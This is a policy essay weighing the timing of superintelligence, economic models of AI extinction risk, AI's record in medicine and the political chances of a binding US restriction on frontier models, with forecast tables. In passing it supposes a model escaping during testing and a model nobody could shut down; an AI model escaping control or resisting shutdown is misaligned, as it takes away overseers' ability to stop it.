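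In comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by noting that patients make the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He also thinks the analysis is useful whoever ought to decide. That is reasonable, but the surgery comparison is persuasive partly because patients choose for themselves, whereas even a vote in Congress would represent only about 4 percent of the people at risk.

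Another weakness is that Bostrom never estimates the chance of defeating aging without superintelligence, though he acknowledges that it would matter a great deal. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

The most serious practical problem is that nobody has measured g, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Researchers would need an accepted way to measure the risk before they could say that a year's work had cut it by a tenth. A pause could also lower g by leaving researchers with weaker models to study. Bostrom deals with some of this uncertainty by making the launch date depend on safety tests, so that developers launch sooner if a system passes and later if it fails. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act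 on them, which is a good argument for giving someone outside the company the power to stop a launch.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting future people. If humanity spread through the nearby galaxies, it could support so many people that each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. This might seem an overwhelming case for speed.

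Galaxies last for billions of years. If a delay of one year loses a billionth of the possible future, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, which would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. By this reasoning, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

Bostrom had already said in his 2003 paper that someone who counted only existing people would have to balance speed against safety, so the 2026 paper is not a complete change of mind. Still, counting only existing people largely determines the 2026 result, and Haggstrom suspects that it also lets Bostrom disown the policy his calculations seem to support. Bostrom replied in his comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he does not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may deserve some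 weight alongside other ethical views, like a party in a parliament.

Even a little concern for future people would justify a much longer delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years, with a 19 percent risk at launch. If existing people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6 percent.

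People can reject calculations about how many people might someday live across the galaxies and still want their unborn grandchildren to exist. Bostrom argues that concern for children and grandchildren roughly balances concern for aging parents, but that argument applies only to relatives who are already alive.

### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asked how much danger people should accept from AI if the benefit is higher incomes rather than longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He also assumes that society can stop using it at any time and keep the income it has gained.

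In Jones's model, how long people should keep running the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. People should keep running the AI until that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

With logarithmic utility, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being whether they are rich or poor. The multiple reaches 10 only after consumption has risen about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent.

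If the value of an extra dollar falls faster as income rises, so that doubling income cuts it by three quarters instead of half, people should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Under this assumption, even unlimited income would make life only a sixth more valuable than it is today, so no one-time risk above 14 percent could be justified.

People will accept more risk for longer lives than for more money, because the value of each extra healthy decade declines more slowly than the value of each extra million dollars. Bostrom notes that in Jones's model the acceptable risk is much higher if AI can also reduce mortality. Someone who expects mainly economic growth from AI should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to end aging.

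Jones's 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value that American regulators typically place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, slightly more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He argues that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety could be justified even without counting future generations.

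A one-year frontier pause would cost about $1,600 per American on the lower estimate. By the same valuation, it would be worth that cost if it permanently reduced each person's risk of death by 0.016 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,000. On the higher estimate, nearly $8,000 per person, the reduction would have to be 0.08 points. Both reductions are far smaller than those needed to justify a pause by avoided economic losses alone.

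A pause can have value even if nobody learns anything during it. Postponing a 1 percent risk of death by a year gives each person, on average, a hundredth of a year of extra life. If 40 years of life are worth $10 million, that extra time is worth $2,500 per person, which covers the lower estimate of the pause's cost but not the higher one. Neither estimate includes the delay to new medicines.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for adopting a new technology slowly, even without a risk of extinction. In their model, industries decide when to adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous, and those that have adopted it cannot easily go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best path is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible harm grows with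 the technology's power, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

This argument applies better to limits on using AI in risky industries than to a halt to training. It also depends on people learning while they wait. If they learn mainly from use, they learn less by waiting and would do better to start with uses where they can reverse a mistake.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

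AI has made measurable contributions to medicine, but nothing close to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Its best-known success is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers design a drug that binds to it, but they cannot tell from the shape whether the drug will help a patient.

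Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trial results through 2023 for drugs discovered with AI. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety in small groups, 21 of 24 succeeded, a higher rate than the industry average. In Phase II, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate. AI seems to help companies design safer molecules. There is little evidence yet that it helps them choose the right biological target, though ten drugs are too few to settle the question.

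The most promising example is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so confirming the result will take a much larger trial. At the start of 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI.

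The evidence for AI in diagnosis is stronger. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44 percent.

AI's effect on science as a whole is harder to measure. A widely discussed 2024 paper claimed that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44 percent more materials, but in 2025 MIT, where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data. Other research finds that scientists who use AI publish far more papers than those who do not, but this may be partly because productive scientists adopt new tools first.

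AlphaFold and the Swedish screening system are specialized programs that needed far less computation than the thresholds in the federal bills, so a frontier pause would not stop work like this. The harm to medicine would come from delaying better general-purpose models, which could help researchers plan experiments or suggest hypotheses. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on a general-purpose model, took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation, which they had not yet published, though their earlier papers contained useful clues.

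### How far trials set the pace

Most of the time between a promising molecule and an approved drug goes into testing. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I. Official review took 1.3 of those years. The group also found that only 7.9 percent of drugs entering trials won approval. If discovery normally takes five years and AI cut that to 18 months, the whole process would still take 12 years.

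Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme example. The company settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing, manufacturing and review took another 11 months, even though governments were desperate to finish.

Delaying AI can still do harm even though drug trials are slow. If every drug needs ten years of testing, one discovered a year late still reaches patients a year late. Trials reduce the harm from delay only when there are too few patients, hospitals or investors to test all the good candidates, because additional discoveries would then have to wait. Even then, better AI models could help by improving the candidates. If the Phase II success rate rose from its average of 29 percent to 40 percent, the share of drugs winning approval would rise from 7.9 percent to about 11 percent without any additional trials.

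Bostrom says that clinical trials would prevent AI systems just short of superintelligence from reducing mortality quickly, but in his model, mortality falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds. If the treatments arrived ten years after launch, his 97 percent threshold would fall by less than one percentage point, even though more than a fifth of people would die before receiving them.

Congress could offset some of the medical harm from a pause by speeding up trials. Cutting a year from every trial would make up for a one-year delay in discovery, and would also bring patients drugs that AI had no part in discovering sooner. The 1992 law on drug review fees is a modest precedent.

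If frontier AI would prevent 1 percent of deaths and give each person saved another ten years, a one-year delay would lose about 6 million years of life. Extinction would take about 330 billion years of life from people alive today. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.002 percentage points. Under Bostrom's assumptions, with a starting risk of 10 percent, the same delay would have to reduce it by about 2.2 points, more than a thousand times as much.

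## How likely a binding restriction is

A binding restriction may never be adopted, even if it would be worthwhile. The claim that its chance is near zero needs a deadline, and a natural choice is January 20, 2029, when President Trump's term ends. To count, a general rule against some frontier models, or a general power to stop them, would have to be in force at the federal or state level by then. The June 2026 export controls don't count because they were neither general nor lasting.

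### What the American cases share

| Case | Who acted | What it bound | Could anyone stop anything? | What drove or killed it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | President | Frontier developers | No | Existing defense law; the next president revoked it | 15 months |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Legislature | Frontier developers | Yes, a model's release | Governor's veto | Never took effect |
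| California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025–26 | Legislatures and governors | Frontier developers | No | Governors accepted disclosure rules | One in force, two start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Controls on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Commerce Department | One company | Yes, foreigners' access | Existing export law | 18 days |
| White House Accord, 2026 | President and six companies | Nobody, legally | No | The summer's hacks | Still a promise |
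| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | House members of both parties | Frontier developers | Yes, if enacted | Dispute over state laws | Not enacted |
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department | Chips | Yes, exports | Rivalry with China | Since 2022, looser in places |
| Local data center votes, 2026 | Voters | Land | Yes, construction | Electricity, water, noise | Too recent to say |
| Texas pause, 2026 | Governor | Grid connections and permits | Yes, new sites | Strain on the grid | Permits resumed within two months |
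| Reactor licensing | Congress | Reactors | Yes | Safety concerns | Since 1954 |
| Proof that drugs work | Congress | Medicines | Yes | Thalidomide | Since 1962 |

Every restriction in the table that has lasted for years governs a physical product: chips, reactors or medicines. The three restrictions on models themselves all failed, though that is a small sample. Governor Newsom vetoed California's, Governor Hochul had New York's removed before she signed the bill, and the Commerce Department lifted its own within three weeks.

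In most of the AI cases, one executive decided the outcome. Forecasting restriction therefore largely means predicting what a few people will do, and they can change their minds much faster than a legislature can. That also makes their decisions fragile. Presidents, governors and agencies acted within days or weeks under existing law and sometimes reversed themselves almost as quickly, while the statutes on reactors and medicines have lasted more than sixty years.

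### The case for near zero

President Trump holds the veto for the whole period, and he has refused to restrict AI even when its developers asked for a slower pace. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If he refuses even when leading companies ask, defeating their lobbyists would not be enough to change his mind.

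Congress has almost no record of regulating AI. As of mid-June, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish intimate images without consent. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, senators still expected none of three prominent AI bills to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

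There is also less time to enact a restriction than the deadline suggests, because a new law may not apply immediately. New York gave companies about a year before its law applied, and Illinois gave them about 18 months. If Congress allowed a year, any bill enacted after January 20, 2028 would take effect too late. A state restriction could take effect sooner, but a company would sue, and a judge might suspend the law during the case.

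### The case against

Governors, not legislatures, stopped the release bans in California and New York, and California will have a new governor in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, and they think states may move faster than Congress. One large state would be enough to impose a binding restriction, and most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California.

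Politicians also change their positions on AI quickly. Governor Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data center permits (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). He still lost his election. Another politician could conclude that he changed position too late, or that changing it didn't help him.

President Trump has reversed himself on AI too. In September he called himself the only guardrail AI needs, and in the same post he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He may well order another restriction, since he took credit for that one.

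The new Congress will include members who campaigned for much stronger measures. Crowell & Moring mention Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, who wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and William Lawrence, who won a Michigan House seat after calling for a pause in AI development. More than two dozen House members, a small share of the 435, have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress after an incident.

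The argument that a binding restriction has a near-zero chance is convincing for a bill passed over a veto, and fairly convincing for any bill the president would have to sign willingly. It is much weaker for state laws and federal agency actions, which do not require him to sign a bill.

### Testing the six arguments

The June export controls are the best evidence that a binding restriction needn't pass through Congress, where a bill can be stopped at many points. Commerce imposed them without a vote, though it could lift them just as easily.

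The midterms are the best test of the industry's political spending. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that well-funded groups favoring faster development struggled to turn spending into victories. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI and classed as "boosters" 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the next day. That count means little unless a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. Money has failed to protect the industry's allies from voters, but it may still be enough to hold the 41 senators needed to block a bill by filibuster.

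Rivalry with China helped produce the export controls on chips, but nobody has used it to justify limiting how American companies train models at home. The rivalry is still a serious obstacle to a halt in training.

The FDA restricted medicines for decades while it was short of reviewers. When a company needs permission to sell a product, officials who cannot judge the product tend to delay it. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, officials have to prove a danger before they can stop a model, so a lack of expertise would make restriction less likely.

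No court has yet struck down a frontier AI law. The closest ruling left Minnesota's nudification ban in force, mainly because xAI had delayed suing. A ban on releasing AI models would raise harder questions about free speech, which remain open.

**Dependence on AI investment.** In November, Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in a scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. The loss did not deter Congress, which responded by pushing for tighter limits on the company's exports. This is an imperfect test of whether dependence on AI investment prevents regulation, because regulation did not cause the fall and the board reinstated the chief executive 11 days after he resigned.

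### What forecasters have said

Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet real money on events, so their prices can be read roughly as probabilities. The wording of each contract matters a great deal.

Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* market pays out if a new federal law forbids the creation of products that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), limits how companies train them, prevents certain uses of them, or restricts trade in them with foreigners. A ban on customer-service chatbots would count, but the FRONTIER Act might not, because it would let an official stop a model without itself forbidding anything. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* recorded a price of 17 percent on June 3, 2026, when traders had bet $31 over the previous day.

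According to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, Polymarket's contract covers a bill that bans creating or releasing specific systems, limits training or use, or requires human oversight. A kill-switch law would probably meet the human oversight condition. The bill must be "signed into federal law", so on a literal reading a veto override would not count. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* put this contract at 9 percent, also on June 3.

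On Metaculus, where people forecast without betting, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent in late July, with 820 forecasters. One new duty on a private developer or user of AI, such as incident reporting, would be enough for a yes, according to the terms reproduced in Mantic's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) includes another question, on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, which is also the deadline used in this section.

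Manifold uses play money, and Mantic carries copies of Manifold's questions. The figures on licenses, tests and incident reports come from Mantic's copy of *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, and the figure on size limits comes from its copy of *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*.

| Platform | Date of forecast | What it asks about | Deadline | Chance | Duty or restriction |
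|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | June 2026 | Ban, training limit, use limit or trade limit | January 1, 2027 | 17% | Restriction, including narrow ones |
| Polymarket | June 2026 | Ban, training limit, use limit or human oversight | December 31, 2026 | 9% | Mostly restriction |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Any new safety requirement | December 31, 2026 | 21% | Duty is enough |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Mandatory safety checks | January 20, 2029 | 25% | Duty is enough |
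| Manifold | October 2025 | Limits on models above a certain size or amount of computation | January 3, 2027 | 13% | Restriction |
| Manifold | February 2026 | Incident reporting | By 2028 | 83% | Duty |
| Manifold | February 2026 | Tests for frontier models | By 2028 | 82% | Duty |
| Manifold | February 2026 | License to develop frontier models | By 2028 | 49% | Restriction |

These numbers are inconsistent. A developer would almost certainly have to pass safety checks to get a license, so a license can hardly be twice as likely as safety checks. Manifold's prices are especially doubtful when few people trade. Mantic's *When will a national law be in force in the US* has the best wording for this purpose, because it requires a law that could in principle stop a company from training or deploying a model. But it gives a 69 percent chance of such a law before 2029 and a 66 percent chance before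 2030, and the chance cannot fall when the deadline is later.

All these forecasts also predate the midterms, and only one was made after the attack on Hugging Face. The prices of contracts that expire around the end of 2026 will probably fall towards zero, whatever the longer-term prospects for regulation. A similar contract for 2025 traded at one cent that December, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025).

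Expert surveys are less useful for predicting what Congress will do because their questions are mostly about what governments should do. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts, 56 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Among the public, 58 percent had the same worry.

The forecasts do not establish a probability for 2029. In the better ones, forecasters did not consider even a new duty likely within about a year, but they did not rule out a restriction.

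### What voters say they want

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major factor. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, that total combines 23 percent who said "crucial" and 33 percent who said "major". They say the question was about data centers, while Crowell & Moring say it was about AI and data centers. Neither wording isolates concern about AI models, and an exit poll samples only people who voted.

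Opposition to data centers is easier to measure. In the same poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported large majorities against local construction in the network's exit poll, and Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed it too.

Large majorities also appear when people are asked about AI itself. Wiblin cites polls in which 67 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly, and four in five wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slowed development. The second result matches a 2025 survey of about 3,100 adults by Gallup, which asked them to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" and developing AI as quickly as possible, so some who chose the rules may have been thinking of privacy.

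In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should do so until it was proven safe and controllable. The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, reported that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, according to Giella. That is weaker evidence of support for a binding restriction, because few people would say they wanted candidates who oppose AI safety.

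A policy with support this broad can still fail to become law. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The following April, a narrower bill got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Opponents of the bill cared more about it than most supporters did, and were more likely to vote on that issue alone.

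Voters also cared more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centers in November. Politicians can satisfy most of the majorities that favor AI regulation by imposing a duty on developers. A senator who votes for incident reporting can truthfully tell the four fifths of the country who want AI safety rules that he voted for such rules, without voting to let anyone stop a model.

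### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a binding restriction could take effect by January 2029 in four ways. The percentages are invented to show how the calculation works.

- Congress overrides a veto: 3 percent.
- The president changes course and signs a bill or issues an order: 10 percent.
- Congress attaches a restriction to a must-pass bill: 10 percent.
- A state enacts a restriction and courts let it take effect: 15 percent.

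If these outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 33%

If the routes are related, the chance of a binding restriction could be from 15 to 38 percent. It is 15 percent if the federal routes succeed only when a state also succeeds, and 38 percent if no two routes ever succeed together. If the routes are independent, the chance without the state route is 21 percent.

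The routes probably depend on one another, because a serious accident would make all of them more likely. Suppose such an accident has a 20 percent chance of happening and would raise the four routes' chances to 11, 30, 30 and 35 percent. For the averages to stay the same, the chances without an accident must be 1, 5, 5 and 10 percent. The chance of at least one restriction is then 72 percent after an accident and 20 percent without one, or 30 percent overall. The shared cause barely changes the total, but it makes a restriction much more likely after an accident than without one.

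Anyone who thinks a binding restriction has almost no chance of passing must think the same of every route to one. If the chances for four routes were 0.5, 1, 1 and 2 percent, the total would be about 4 percent. That position is coherent, but it requires being as confident that California won't impose a restriction as that Congress won't.

The calculation also counts a new power even if officials never use it. If they used it in one case out of four, the chance that they would stop a model would be about 8 percent.

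### A serious accident

Wiblin expects the next shocking incident to change what voters want from a law. So far, legislators have tried to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. He thinks that after a bad enough accident, the public might want interference for its own sake, and legislators who know little about AI would write the rules. He therefore advises people to draft good laws now.

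The cause of an accident has to be clear before the accident can lead to a binding restriction, because legislators cannot easily regulate AI when its role is unclear. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. They made people more worried about AI, though AI may not have caused them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that investigators had found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by a foreign state.

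Even when the cause of an incident is clear, the government often responds first by imposing a duty on companies, such as reporting. In May 2021 a criminal cyberattack forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration used existing powers to make pipeline companies report cyberattacks, and in March 2022 Congress passed a broader reporting law. A similar AI incident would probably make mandatory reporting very likely, but a government power to stop models only somewhat more likely.

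The kind of harm also matters. People can blame a cyberattack on poor security, and a company can promise to fix it. That promise would be less convincing for a model that nobody could shut down, so such an incident would give the strongest push towards a binding restriction.

### Europe's power over American models

The European Union could restrict an American model even if no American official acted. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce such a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million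 euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

A European order might have some of the same effects as an American restriction, though it would not count as one. A developer that wanted to sell in Europe might add safeguards everywhere, since maintaining two versions of a model is expensive. It could also withhold the model from Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could interpret images from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules there. Blocking a region is much easier than screening customers by nationality, which Anthropic could not do reliably in June.

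The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore do little about a new model that escaped during a test in California. It might also hesitate to restrict a leading American product if it expected the president to retaliate with tariffs.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 Max shows how an accident and foreign rules could together lead to a binding restriction. After the second of two crashes, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the plane within a day, and European regulators did so on March 12. The Federal Aviation Administration at first insisted that the plane was safe. On March 13, President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too, even though Boeing was one of the country's largest exporters and its main rival was European. American airlines could not fly passengers on it again until late 2020. But the crashes had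 killed 346 people, and the agency already had the power to ground the plane.
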